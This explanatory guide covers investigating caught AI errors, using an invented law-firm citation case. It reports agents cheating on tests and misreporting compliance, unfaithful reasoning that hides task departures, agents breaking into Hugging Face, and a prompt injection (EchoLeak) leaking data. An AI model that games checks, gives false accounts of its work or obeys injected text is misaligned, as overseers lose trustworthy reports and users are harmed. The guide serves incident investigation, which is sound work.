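# After an AI error is caught: finding its cause and the similar errors that escaped review

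## Fixing an output, explaining it and finding others like it

When someone notices in time that an AI system has produced a wrong or harmful output, fixing that output is usually quick. Investigating the error is a separate job, which involves finding out why the system made it and how many similar errors went unnoticed. AI developers do this work on their own systems, and the law firms, hospitals, software companies and public offices that use the models do it too, with fewer resources. The methods come partly from research on language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI assistants, and partly from older fields such as quality management and nuclear safety, which supplied most of the vocabulary.

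In an invented example, a law firm has used an AI assistant since January to draft research memos. In June a senior lawyer reviews a memo on whether a shop tenant may withhold rent, and looks up the seven court decisions it cites. Six are real, but the seventh does not exist, though its name, court and year are plausible. Lawyers have filed court papers with citations like this in real cases, but this memo has not yet left the firm.

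The lawyer can replace the citation in ten minutes, which corrects the memo but changes neither the assistant nor the 400 memos it has already drafted. She can also investigate why the assistant produced the citation. Finding the cause may show her how to prevent another invented citation, but it does not remove the cause or help a client who already has a bad memo. Or the firm can check the other memos. If it finds three more invented decisions, including one in advice from March that a client has already followed, it can warn that client, but the assistant will keep inventing decisions as often as before.

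The citation in the rent memo is a near miss, an error that someone caught before it caused harm. The one in the March advice is an escaped error, one that went into use after passing review or without any review. An escaped error may not have done any damage yet. Whether an error is caught or escapes can depend on which lawyer had time to look things up that day.

### Correction and corrective action

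ISO 9000, the International Organization for Standardization's (ISO) vocabulary for quality management, has separate terms for fixing a faulty thing and for removing the cause of the fault. The 2015 edition, which the Bureau of Indian Standards (2015) adopted as a national standard, defines a correction as an "action to eliminate a detected nonconformity", where a nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement. It defines a corrective action as an "action to eliminate the cause of a nonconformity and to prevent recurrence". ISO's *Quality management — Fundamentals and vocabulary* (2026) replaced that edition in May 2026 and modified some definitions. The 2015 definition of corrective action appears almost unchanged in ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for organisations that provide or use AI, published in India as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence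 — Management System* (2024).

Replacing the false citation is a correction, and so is having a lawyer rewrite the whole memo by hand, because neither changes the assistant. Asking the assistant for a fresh draft, probably the most common response, is also a correction. It counts as rework, which a glossary from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives as an example of correction. A corrective action would be a change to the assistant's instructions or to the database it searches, if one of those had caused the error. Under the same glossary, a correction and a corrective action can be carried out together. According to another IAEA glossary, a nonconformity can have more than one cause, which matters a good deal for AI.

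### Where the cause of an AI error can lie

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Suppose that after the words "as the court held in" the name of a real case has a probability of 60 per cent, and various invented names make up the rest. The same request may then produce one memo that cites a real decision and another that cites an invented one. Once the software has drawn an invented name, the most likely next tokens are a court, a year and a page number that fit it, and no step in the process checks whether the case exists.

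Operators can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, until the software always picks the most probable token. Even then, identical requests sometimes give different answers, because tiny differences in the arithmetic, which depend on what else the computers are processing, can change which token is picked when two are almost equally probable. So a clean memo on a rerun proves little. If a request produces a false citation one time in twenty, ten reruns will all be clean about 60 per cent of the time.

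The probabilities depend on the model's weights (the numbers set in training) and on the text the model receives. That text includes standing instructions, the user's request, any accompanying documents (the context), and whatever the model's tools return, such as search results. Software called the harness supplies the instructions, tools and memory. The serving software runs beneath the harness, feeding text to the model and performing the random draws. A fault in any of these can put a false citation into a memo.

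| Where the cause lies | What it could be at the law firm | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training left the model prone to write a plausible citation when it has no real one | The model's developer |
| Instructions | The firm's template demands a citation for every point of law | The firm |
| Context | Notes pasted into the request contain a misremembered case name | The lawyer making the request |
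| Tools | The login to the case database has expired, and every search comes back empty | The firm or the database company |
| Serving software | A fault cuts off long inputs, and with them a list of real decisions | Whoever runs the model |

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan sort the causes of incidents differently. Their framework covers agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using tools, and it has three categories. System factors are choices in design and development, contextual factors include the tools an agent has available, and cognitive errors are flaws in functions like understanding information or making decisions. In their example, a prompt injection, which is a piece of hostile text, causes an agent to send a user's private information to a third party. Better filtering of inputs would help on the system side, and barring the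 agent from websites known to hold such text would help on the contextual side. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that the line between system and contextual factors can blur.

In this scheme, cognitive errors are closest to the incident, but they arise because of the other factors. If the law firm concludes that "the model carried on as if an empty search did not matter," it has described a cognitive error, perhaps correctly, but has not explained why the search was empty or why the model wrote a citation anyway.

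### Root causes and contributing causes

The strictest working definitions of root and contributing causes come from nuclear power. The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives them in its *Supplemental Inspection Program* (2022), for inspectors of reactors whose performance has declined. A root cause is the basic reason for a problem, and a valid one generally passes four tests: the problem would not have occurred without it, removing it will prevent a recurrence, removing it will also prevent similar problems, and it is specific enough that the plant's operator can realistically correct it. A contributing cause helped to bring about the problem but would not have produced it alone.

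These definitions need adjusting for language models, because the first two tests assume that a set-up either always produces the fault or never does. The law firm's faulty set-up may give a sound memo nineteen times in twenty, and a repaired one may still invent a decision once in several thousand runs. For a model, a root cause is something whose removal would have made the error much rarer, and showing this takes many runs.

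Root and contributing causes can also overlap. Suppose the database login expired on 3 May, so the search for the rent memo returned nothing, and the template required a citation anyway. Neither condition alone would have produced the false citation, so each is a contributing cause under the NRC's wording. But removing either one would probably have prevented the error, so by that test the firm has two root causes. A request for "recent" decisions on a point with few of them might be a contributing cause if it made an invented citation more likely without being necessary for it.

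If a root cause must be something the investigator can correct, then the root cause of an error depends on who is investigating. Under the NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 2 (Regulatory Response) Inputs* (2026), a procedure for checking a plant operator's own investigation, lightning can be one cause of a problem but not a root cause, in part because the operator cannot stop it from striking again. Failing to plan for lightning can be a root cause. Similarly, a law firm that rents its model from a developer cannot retrain it, so the firm's root causes will lie in its template, tools and checks. The developer can retrain the model, so it can reasonably investigate why the model tends to invent citations. The firm and the developer can therefore correctly identify different root causes for the same false citation.

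The same NRC procedure lists common mistakes in root cause analysis, several of which are easy to make when the error is an AI's. One is to give a cause that only renames the effect. "The model hallucinated" does this, since "hallucination" is the usual word for a model's inventing things. Another is to name a category of causes, such as "human error", and stop there. A third is to treat the breach of a rule as the cause. "The lawyer did not follow the policy on checking citations" doesn't explain why she didn't follow it, or why the draft contained an error. Investigators also overlook negative causes, which can be read as things that were missing. At the law firm, the missing thing might be a line in the template telling the assistant to leave a gap when a search finds nothing.

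### Extent of condition and extent of cause

Going through the other memos can mean two different searches, which nuclear inspectors distinguish. The NRC defines "extent of condition" as how far the actual fault exists elsewhere in the plant, and "extent of cause" as the potential for the root cause to exist in other processes, programmes, equipment or human performance. From here on, "extent review" covers both.

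In the NRC's example of the difference, staff had misaligned a safety injection system, which supplies cooling water to a reactor in an emergency. An extent-of-condition review would look for the same misalignment in other equipment. The fire protection staff instead considered the root causes and saw that these could also affect the fire suppression systems, which used the same method of tagging and alignment. The plant changed the control procedure for fire suppression and trained the staff, although the NRC mentions no misaligned fire system.

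At the law firm, a review of the extent of condition looks for invented decisions in the other 400 memos. It can begin within the hour because it doesn't require knowing why the error happened. A review of the extent of cause has to wait for at least a provisional explanation. If the expired login caused the error, every task that relied on the same database is suspect, including client letters and contract reviews that cite no decisions but may misstate the law. A search for invented case names would miss these.

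### The usual order of steps

Whatever their field, investigators tend to follow a similar order. They preserve the evidence, contain the problem, describe it, form rival explanations, test them, look for other cases, change something, and check that the change worked. ISO/IEC 42001 formally requires much of this sequence. Under the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, an organisation first controls and corrects the fault and deals with the consequences. It then reviews the fault, determines its causes, and determines whether similar faults exist or could occur. Next, it takes any action needed and reviews whether the action was effective.

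An organisation has to preserve the evidence before correcting the error, because the correction can destroy it. If the lawyer types a real citation over the false one and saves the file, the firm may lose its only copy of the error. The firm needs the original draft, the template as it stood that day, the version of the model, and the transcript, which is the stored record of the model's input, reasoning, actions and output in one run. Much of this soon disappears, since developers replace models and systems delete old logs. ISO/IEC 42001 calls for event logs at least while an AI system is in use, so an organisation that conforms to it will have some logs to examine.

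To contain the problem, the firm can hold back all AI-drafted memos until somebody has looked up their citations. Describing the problem takes care, because a citation to a decision that does not exist and a citation to a real decision with the wrong page number look alike at first glance but suggest different causes. The NRC also expects a description to include when the problem began, how long it lasted and any earlier chances to notice it.

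Each rival explanation should then predict something that the others do not. If the expired login is the only cause, the transcript will show an empty search, and the false citations will all date from after 3 May. If the invented name came from somebody's notes, it will appear in the text of the request. If the template is the cause, invented decisions will also appear in memos for which the search worked but found nothing relevant. The NRC procedure has investigators explain why they ruled out the alternatives, which is sensible because people usually stop at the first plausible explanation.

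The search for other cases tests the explanation as well as measuring the damage. One of the invented decisions was in advice from March, two months before the login expired, so the expired login cannot explain every case. If the firm had only renewed the login, errors like the one in March would have continued. Guidance on extent of condition from EFCOG, an association of contractors that run US Department of Energy sites, warns against "a checklist mentality" and allows for this kind of movement between steps. The need for an extent review may be obvious at the outset, emerge during the causal analysis, or become clear only when corrective action has begun, and new information can mean analysing the problem again.

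The last step, checking that the fix worked, is easy to do badly when the error is rare. If one memo in 200 contained an invented decision before the firm changed its template, 50 clean memos afterwards are weak evidence of success, because a run of 50 would be clean about 78 per cent of the time even without the change. The NRC requires a measure of success for every corrective action, and a firm should choose its measure before making the change. NRC inspectors also look at earlier attempts to fix the problem. In one of their examples, a tagging error has left a valve in the wrong position at a plant that had responded to a similar error by training the individuals involved. The new investigation has to explain why that training was not enough. Similarly, a law firm that has already sent round a reminder about checking citations should explain why the reminder did not prevent the new error.

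### Why near misses are worth investigating and seldom get it

The rent memo did the firm no harm, while the March advice may lose it a client, even though both came from the same template. Whether an invented decision does harm depends on what happens afterward, so a near miss can provide the same information about causes as a harmful error. It is also easier to study, because nobody has yet been hurt or hired a lawyer and the evidence is fresh.

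It is easy to lose, though. Once corrected, the memo looks like any memo that was right from the start. No client complains, the deadline has not moved, and the person who caught the error has done her job by fixing it. She may take the catch as proof that review works, a reaction that researchers have studied in the field. Formal rules do not always counter this. ISO/IEC 42001 requires corrective actions to be appropriate to the effects of the fault, and on a literal reading a near miss had no effects. In the European Union, a model provider's report on a serious incident is to contain a root cause analysis and any connected patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal. Near misses therefore appear in that report only after something serious has happened.

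After a significant problem at a plant, NRC inspectors examine why staff did not identify it at "a precursor level", while it was still minor. Staff may, for example, have failed to recognise the problem, enter it in the corrective action programme, or see its importance for safety. A lawyer who quietly replaces a citation has recognised the error but not recorded it. If a client later sues over another memo, the firm will have no record of the warning it had in June.

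Near misses are a biased sample of errors because they include only those a reviewer could catch. A citation to a nonexistent decision is about the easiest to catch, since one search exposes it. When the memo cites a real decision for something the court never held, finding the error takes an hour's reading. Few errors of this kind will be among the firm's near misses, but many may have escaped review.

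## Reading the record and asking the model why

The lawyer who found the invented decision in the rent memo can start by reading the stored record of the run and asking the assistant why it cited the case. Both take little effort. The record is more reliable than the assistant's answer, but it helps only if the firm was already storing the right information before anyone noticed the error.

### What to store

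Many ordinary programs stop with an error message when they fail. An agent can carry on and deliver a wrong result without any sign of error, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out. An organisation therefore has to log every run, including the thousands it will never look at.

The framework in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* also lists what investigators need to tell system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors apart: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools. The logs should cover the harness as well as the model, because the harness can lose text on its way to the model. A coding agent may fail to fix a bug, for example, because it never received all the error messages. Applied to the law firm, and with the reviewer's decision added, the list looks like this:

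| What to store | What the firm cannot settle without it |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the model, with a log of changes to model and harness | Whether an update introduced the error, and whether a rerun uses the same model |
| Full input as the model received it, including standing instructions | Whether the template demanded a citation, or the software cut off part of the request |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature and random seed | How far chance could have affected the output |
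| Text of retrieved documents and pasted notes | Whether the invented name came from a source |
| Tool calls, with their results and error messages | Whether the assistant searched at all, and whether the search failed or found nothing |
| Reasoning text | Whether the assistant noted the empty search before it cited a case |
| Reviewer's decision, with the time and what the reviewer checked | Whether the error passed a review or nobody reviewed the memo |

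A link to a web page is a poor substitute for its text, since the page may change before anyone investigates. Investigators also need to know whether the tools were working at the time. If a search returned nothing because a login had expired, they can't tell that from the empty result unless the log also includes the database's error message.

The same framework discusses EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public information showed that the harness had not filtered the email and that the assistant had access to the inbox. It did not show whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or had identified them and complied anyway. Determining which happened would require the activity logs and the reasoning text, which outsiders did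 not have.

Retention periods are often shorter than the time an error takes to surface. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* reports that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the developer stored nothing. A law firm that discovered in June that its March advice was wrong would find that the developer no longer had a copy. The paper recommends keeping complete logs for an initial period, and keeping them longer where errors are more likely or more serious. To do this, the firm has to keep its own copies, and because these will contain clients' secrets, it also has to decide who may read them.

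### Finding the first wrong step

A lawyer can read the whole transcript of an AI's work on one memo, but agents that work for hours leave far longer records. According to *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026), investigators worked through more than 70,000 messages and files after agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in 2026. Each pass over the record turned up evidence that earlier passes had missed.

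A long run may contain several mistakes, some of which make no difference to the result. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) calls a mistake in a failed run a decisive error if the run would have succeeded had that action been replaced with a correct one and the later steps followed from it. If several steps qualify, the earliest counts as the cause. The definition resembles the nuclear inspectors' first test for a root cause, that the problem would not have occurred without it.

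*DeFA* (2026) gives an example from a team of agents answering a question about films. At step 12 one agent retrieves a table of rankings, at step 16 another uses it to compare two rankings, and at step 19 the system outputs the resulting count. The wrong answer appears at step 19, but the decisive error is the comparison at step 16.

Making this judgement by hand is slow. Zhang and colleagues collected failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents work together, and three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each. The 184 labels took them 84 hours, about 27 minutes each. Each expert was unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of the cases, which they settled by discussion. They also had to imagine how the corrected run would have gone, because the labelling did not involve resampling (running the model again from a chosen point).

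Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o, acting as a model grader, a language model that classifies or scores other outputs. Given the whole log, GPT-4o identified the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time on average. It found the right step most often when it read the log one step at a time, but still in only 14.2 per cent of cases. In the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, every method scored close to zero.

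Current models do better on the same benchmark but still miss many errors. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested five commercial models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The models found the decisive step in 43 to 52 per cent of short runs, which averaged nine steps, and in 25 to 39 per cent of longer ones, which averaged 29. In smaller open models, simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity located the step far more often than the models' answers did. For one model, the rate on short runs was 48 per cent with a classifier, against 14 per cent for the model's answers. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models hold information that their answers leave out. That may be right, but only the classifiers had learned from labelled runs, so some of the gap could come from regularities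 in the labels. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) identifies one such regularity, the position of the labelled step in the log, as the main confound in tests of this kind.

There is reason to doubt high scores on other benchmarks too. Researchers often plant errors in otherwise sound runs so that they know the right answer. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, showed that planting can leave traces. A simple word-based classifier found the planted error in all 311 runs of a game-playing agent, even though it was given each step's reasoning separately and could not compare steps. GPT-4.1, given the full runs, found 58.8 per cent of the errors. Small models trained on the benchmark's labels scored almost 100 per cent, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added harmless reasoning text after the error.

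On a second benchmark, which mixed planted and natural failures, a similar classifier and GPT-4.1 tied at 50.3 per cent. On the natural failures alone, GPT-4.1 was right in 54.5 per cent of cases and the classifier in 20 per cent, although the planted and natural failures also came from different kinds of task. An organisation buying a tool to diagnose its agents should ask how the tool performs on natural failures.

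Graders also settle on the first plausible cause, as human investigators do, and very long logs make this weakness more apparent. Raj and colleagues assembled 50 failures whose logs had a median length of 286,000 tokens, and asked graders to classify the first consequential error. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.471 on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking it to reconsider its answer over three more turns raised the score only to 0.479, while telling it to challenge the answer and look for evidence it had not yet read raised the score to 0.608. GPT-5.5 improved equally under both instructions. Extra turns are most useful when graders still have evidence to read. With short logs, where they had already seen nearly everything, the extra turns often led them to change a right answer to a wrong one.

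Having several models grade the same log is also of limited help. In *ReCast* (2026), three models from different companies labelled 1,496 failed runs. They agreed unanimously on 766, and 384 needed human review. Even when all the graders agree, they can all be wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) uses agreement among automated graders to sort cases, but has a named person decide the cause. That person signs the conclusion, and the organisation stores it separately from the machine's proposal. The paper also warns against blaming the model before checking the test equipment.

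If the log contains every tool call, a rule-based check can find some of the problems a human reader would. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of agents that extract data from datasheets, such a check agreed with a human reader on 24 of 27 runs. It raised no false alarms, but it missed three of the six runs in which the human had found a problem.

Even a weak grader can narrow the search for an error. When GPT-4o read each of Zhang and colleagues' longer logs all at once, it came within five steps of the decisive error 43 per cent of the time. Across all the failures of one system, it also correctly identified the agent most often to blame, and that may be enough for a team deciding which component to repair first.

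### What the reasoning text leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text often reads like an explanation of the error. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines a chain of thought as faithful if the steps it describes correspond to the process that produced the answer. Researchers cannot easily observe that process, so they look for inconsistencies. For example, they may add a hint that changes the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

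How well a model's written reasoning reflects what produced its answer depends on the model and the task. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by inserting mistakes into the reasoning or rewording it. Answers sometimes depended heavily on the text and sometimes hardly at all, and larger models were less faithful on most of the tasks studied. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that later models, trained specifically to reason, described the hints that had influenced them much more reliably than older kinds of model did.

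The most useful recent result for investigators concerns where an influence comes from. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models questions on which people disagree, such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees. Each question came with evidence of the user's own views, placed either in the user's message or, with identical wording, in the result of a tool call. The evidence was either a plain summary of the user's preference or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it. Among the answers that followed the preference, the researchers counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

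All 15 models recorded that decision less often when the evidence came through a tool, and also when they had to infer the preference. The gap between evidence from the user's message and evidence from a tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. Telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap. Telling them to attribute information to its source narrowed it in seven models, in some cases by making the reasoning less informative about the user's message.

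The experiment was about opinions, and its results may not apply to case citations. Still, if the assistant got a misremembered case name from a document it retrieved, the law firm should not count on finding that in the assistant's reasoning, and the retrieved text in the log is better evidence.

A model's reasoning can also hide a departure from the task behind a reasonable-sounding explanation. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models stayed faithful to source texts. With opposing sources, 65.1 per cent of the reasoning texts from a Claude Sonnet model contained an argument that the source was misinformation, and the output then departed from it. In GPT-4o's main failure, the reasoning discussed the document's structure and never mentioned the departure. DeepSeek-V3 was the most faithful of the three. Someone who read only Claude's reasoning would see a responsible argument,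 and would need the original instruction to notice that the model had replaced the task with another one.

### Asking afterwards

When someone asks a model why it made an error, the model treats the question as a new request. It receives the earlier conversation as text, along with the question, and writes an answer token by token. Another model could read the same conversation and offer an explanation too. It matters whether the model that made the error has additional access to its own workings, which researchers call privileged access.

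Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether 12 models could predict their own behaviour, such as giving up a correct answer when a user objects. Across nine tests, they measured how often each model showed the behaviour in different situations and asked it to predict the rates. The predictions correlated with behaviour at 0.04, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. Showing the models the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. The same models' predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched their behaviour slightly better, at 0.28, and the average of other models' predictions about themselves reached 0.35. The largest models were no better at identifying their own tendencies.

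The answers also flattered the models, which gave rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found a similarly weak link between models' descriptions of themselves and human ratings of their behaviour, with an average correlation of 0.09. Models that described themselves as wordy did not reliably write more.

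These studies concern general tendencies, so they are most relevant to questions such as "Do you invent citations when a search fails?" For explanations of a single past output, *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses a different test, which is whether the explanation predicts what happens when somebody edits the request. In the paper's main example, Google's Gemma model misstated the range of a short function that returns random numbers. One explanation was that the parameter names "max" and "min" had misled it. Neutral names reduced the error rate from 26 in 30 answers to 1 in 30, as that explanation would predict.

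The same researchers trained models on the results of thousands of such experiments. The models became better at predicting which edits would change their own behaviour, but a different model trained on the same data predicted this equally well, so there was no sign that the models had privileged access to their own workings. Training models to write free-form explanations had mixed results. On new cases, these explanations misled strong readers with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

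Other work is more favourable to introspection. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that a trained model can describe its own behaviour better than the explanations it was trained on, and presents this as evidence for a form of privileged access. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which models detected changes that researchers had made to their internal activity. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models for a small edit that would change their own answer, and the larger models more often proposed one that worked. None of these findings yet lets an investigator tell from the answer alone whether a particular explanation is true.

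### Admissions and false confessions

Asking a model whether something went wrong is simpler than asking why, but models admit errors at very different rates. In *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers 44 model versions, agents faced tests that conflicted with their instructions, and some cheated to pass. About 83 per cent of the final reports from honest runs mentioned the conflict, compared with about 51 per cent of those from runs with cheating. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) examined reports written after an agent had broken a rule. One Gemma model falsely reported compliance in 12 of 20 cases, while a Qwen model did so in none of 10. The models that broke rules most often also tended to disclose it least, which makes their reports the least informative.

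A model that admits its errors may stop doing so after an update. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained the same small model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding correct solutions but not admissions of failure. The share of puzzles solved stayed between 34 and 49 per cent, while the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 26 to 90 per cent. Tiny differences in the computer's rounding were enough to change how the training turned out. Larger models' admission rates also varied, but the pattern was less clear because their success rates varied too. Adding a penalty that kept the model close to its starting behaviour on failed puzzles made the admissions more consistent, but somewhat lowered the small models' success rate. A firm that relies on a model's admissions should test them again after an upgrade.

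Models also confess to things they have not done. In *Did you lie?* (2026), a Llama model that had not been trained to invent citations admitted to inventing them in response to 8 of 40 relevant questions. Two Qwen models each admitted this once. The Llama model's admissions may not have been entirely false, since any language model may occasionally invent a citation, but it confessed to self-promotion almost as often.

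The wording of a question can determine the model's answer. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested three versions of a question on models with implanted faults, and the rate of confession varied greatly between versions. A control model without an implanted fault gave a specific, alarming-sounding confession, and the question largely determined its details. If a lawyer asks "Why did you make up that case to satisfy the template?", the model will probably answer that it made up the case to satisfy the template.

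The LessWrong post *off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, about training models to admit errors, uses a sensible measure. It is the rate of confession after wrong answers minus the rate after right ones. Suppose the law firm's assistant admits to an invented decision in 60 per cent of the memos that contain one and in 20 per cent of those that do not. Even with this respectable difference of 40 points, if four of the firm's 400 memos contain an invented decision, asking about every memo would produce two or three true confessions and about 79 false ones.

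### Using the answer as a lead

Self-reports are still worth collecting. Asking a question takes a minute and can suggest a cause that nobody had considered. The reasoning text sometimes reveals what the output hides. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* describes a case in which an OpenAI agent's chain of thought plainly showed its plan to cheat on an evaluation by skipping tests. About half of the cheating agents' reports in the 44-version study mentioned the conflict. Anthropic asked Claude models follow-up questions when it investigated their cybersecurity incidents in 2026.

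Checking a lead can also be inexpensive. In the study by Karvonen and colleagues, an automated investigation with 5 to 15 edits to the request cost one or two dollars, less than a few minutes of a lawyer's time. Such a check requires access to the same model and a complete copy of the request.

The evidence suggests that the lawyer should first save the transcript and ask her questions in a copy, to keep them out of the record. She should begin with an open question that names no cause, then try several wordings and run each more than once. An explanation that changes with the wording probably comes from the question. One that stays the same is more likely to be the real cause, but a model can also consistently repeat a common belief about AI assistants.

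To test whether the assistant has special knowledge of itself, she can give the transcript to a different model and ask why the first one made the error. If both give the same explanation, it may well be right, but it doesn't show that the assistant has such knowledge. She should also ask the assistant about errors in some memos she knows are sound, to learn how often it confesses falsely. She should count refusals separately. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) sorts replies into confessions, denials and others, so a model that declines to assess its answer isn't counted as standing by it.

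The most useful follow-up question asks for an explanation that evidence could show to be false. An answer like "I was trying to be helpful" gives the firm nothing to check. But if the assistant answers that it cited the case because its search came back empty, the firm can look for the empty search in the log, then run the request again with the search working.

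## Rerunning the case with one thing changed

To find out whether the empty search caused the false citation, the firm needs more than one rerun with the search working. It needs to send the request many times as it was, then many times with the search working, and compare how often each version produces a false citation.

### A frequent error or a rare draw

The firm can't tell from the original transcript whether the request often produces an invented decision or rarely does. It can find out by sending the same request 100 times, with the same template, documents and settings. If 40 of the memos cite an invented decision, the request has a strong tendency to go wrong, and the firm should look for the cause. If only one does, the memo the lawyer read in June was unusual.

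"Why did the assistant write this?" combines two questions. The first is why an invented decision was as probable as it was, and the answer lies somewhere in the weights, instructions, context, tools or serving software. The second is why this particular run produced one, given that probability. The only answer is that the software drew those tokens, much as a die comes up six. The firm can lower the probability, but the draw has no cause that anyone could remove. When an investigator compares the bad run with a clean one, there may therefore be no condition that explains the difference.

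Even a rare error matters to an organisation that generates many outputs. At a rate of one invented decision per 100 memos, a firm with 400 memos should expect about four.

Good outcomes can also be due to luck. In one incident described in Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents*, an internal research model stopped an attack as soon as it identified its target as real. When Anthropic reran the episode, the model usually continued attacking. A firm that saw only the original run might have overestimated the model's restraint.

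### Why an exact replay can fail

Setting the temperature to zero often fails to reproduce the same memo word for word, so an investigator may still need to do all this counting. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, explains why. The company gave a Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and eight as New York City.

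The differences begin with rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. If it adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server handles many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The server would repeat its results exactly with the same batch, but the batch depends on how busy the server is, which a customer can neither see nor control. Once rounding changes which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, the rest of the text can differ too.

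*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* adds that the number and type of graphics processors affect the output. Reasoning models are especially sensitive, because an early rounding difference can change the chain of thought and sometimes the answer.

Organisations that run their own models can prevent this variation. Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. The new software was slower, and even its better version took 42 seconds on a test job that normally took 26. A law firm that rents its model usually cannot make this change. Failing to reproduce the false citation does not mean that the record is wrong or that the lawyer misremembered.

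Even a perfect replay would only repeat one output, without showing how likely that output was. Reruns at temperature zero can also mislead if the assistant originally ran at a higher setting. If a real case has a probability of 60 per cent and an invented one 40, the software at temperature zero will always pick the real case, and the error will seem to be gone. To measure the original error rate, the firm has to keep the original temperature.

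### Removing one document

Suppose the request for the rent memo included a colleague's notes on an earlier dispute. The firm removes the notes, changes nothing else and runs the request another 100 times. This time 12 memos cite an invented decision, compared with 40 before.

The difference is 28 percentage points, but another 200 runs would give a slightly different figure. The standard error of the difference is √(0.40 × 0.60/100 + 0.12 × 0.88/100), or about 5.9 points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 16 to 40 points, so chance is a poor explanation for the drop. If the firm had done only ten runs of each version and found four errors against one, the interval would have run from roughly −6 to 66 points, and the firm could not have ruled out that the notes had no effect.

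The experiment shows that the notes raise the error rate for this request with this model. If the notes never prevent an error that would otherwise have happened, they cause about 28 of every 40 errors. There is then a 70 per cent chance that they caused the error in the June memo, and nobody can be more certain than that about a single memo.

It remains unclear why the notes cause errors. They may contain a misremembered case name, or they may make the request longer and the instruction about sources easier to miss. Substituting harmless notes of the same length would help distinguish between these explanations. The 12 errors that remain must have some other cause, and neither rate can be applied to the firm's other 400 memos, most of which had different notes or none.

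The firm can test an instruction, a search result or a version of the model in the same way. If the previous version makes five errors and the current one makes 40, the update caused the increase, and going back to the old version is a possible fix. But two versions differ in so many ways that the comparison cannot show which change was responsible.

Before running any of these tests, the firm should decide whether to count any invented decision as the error or only the one in the June memo. It should alternate the two versions of the request over the same few hours, in case the provider changes something in the meantime. If a model grader does the counting, the comparison is usually more trustworthy than either rate alone, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient affects both sides. Anthropic had most confidence in such comparisons for this reason.

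### Restarting partway through the reasoning

An investigator can also resample from partway through the transcript, keeping the text up to a chosen sentence and having the model continue from there many times. If 10 per cent of continuations end in an invented decision when they start just before a sentence, and 60 per cent do when they start just after it, the sentence made an invented decision more likely.

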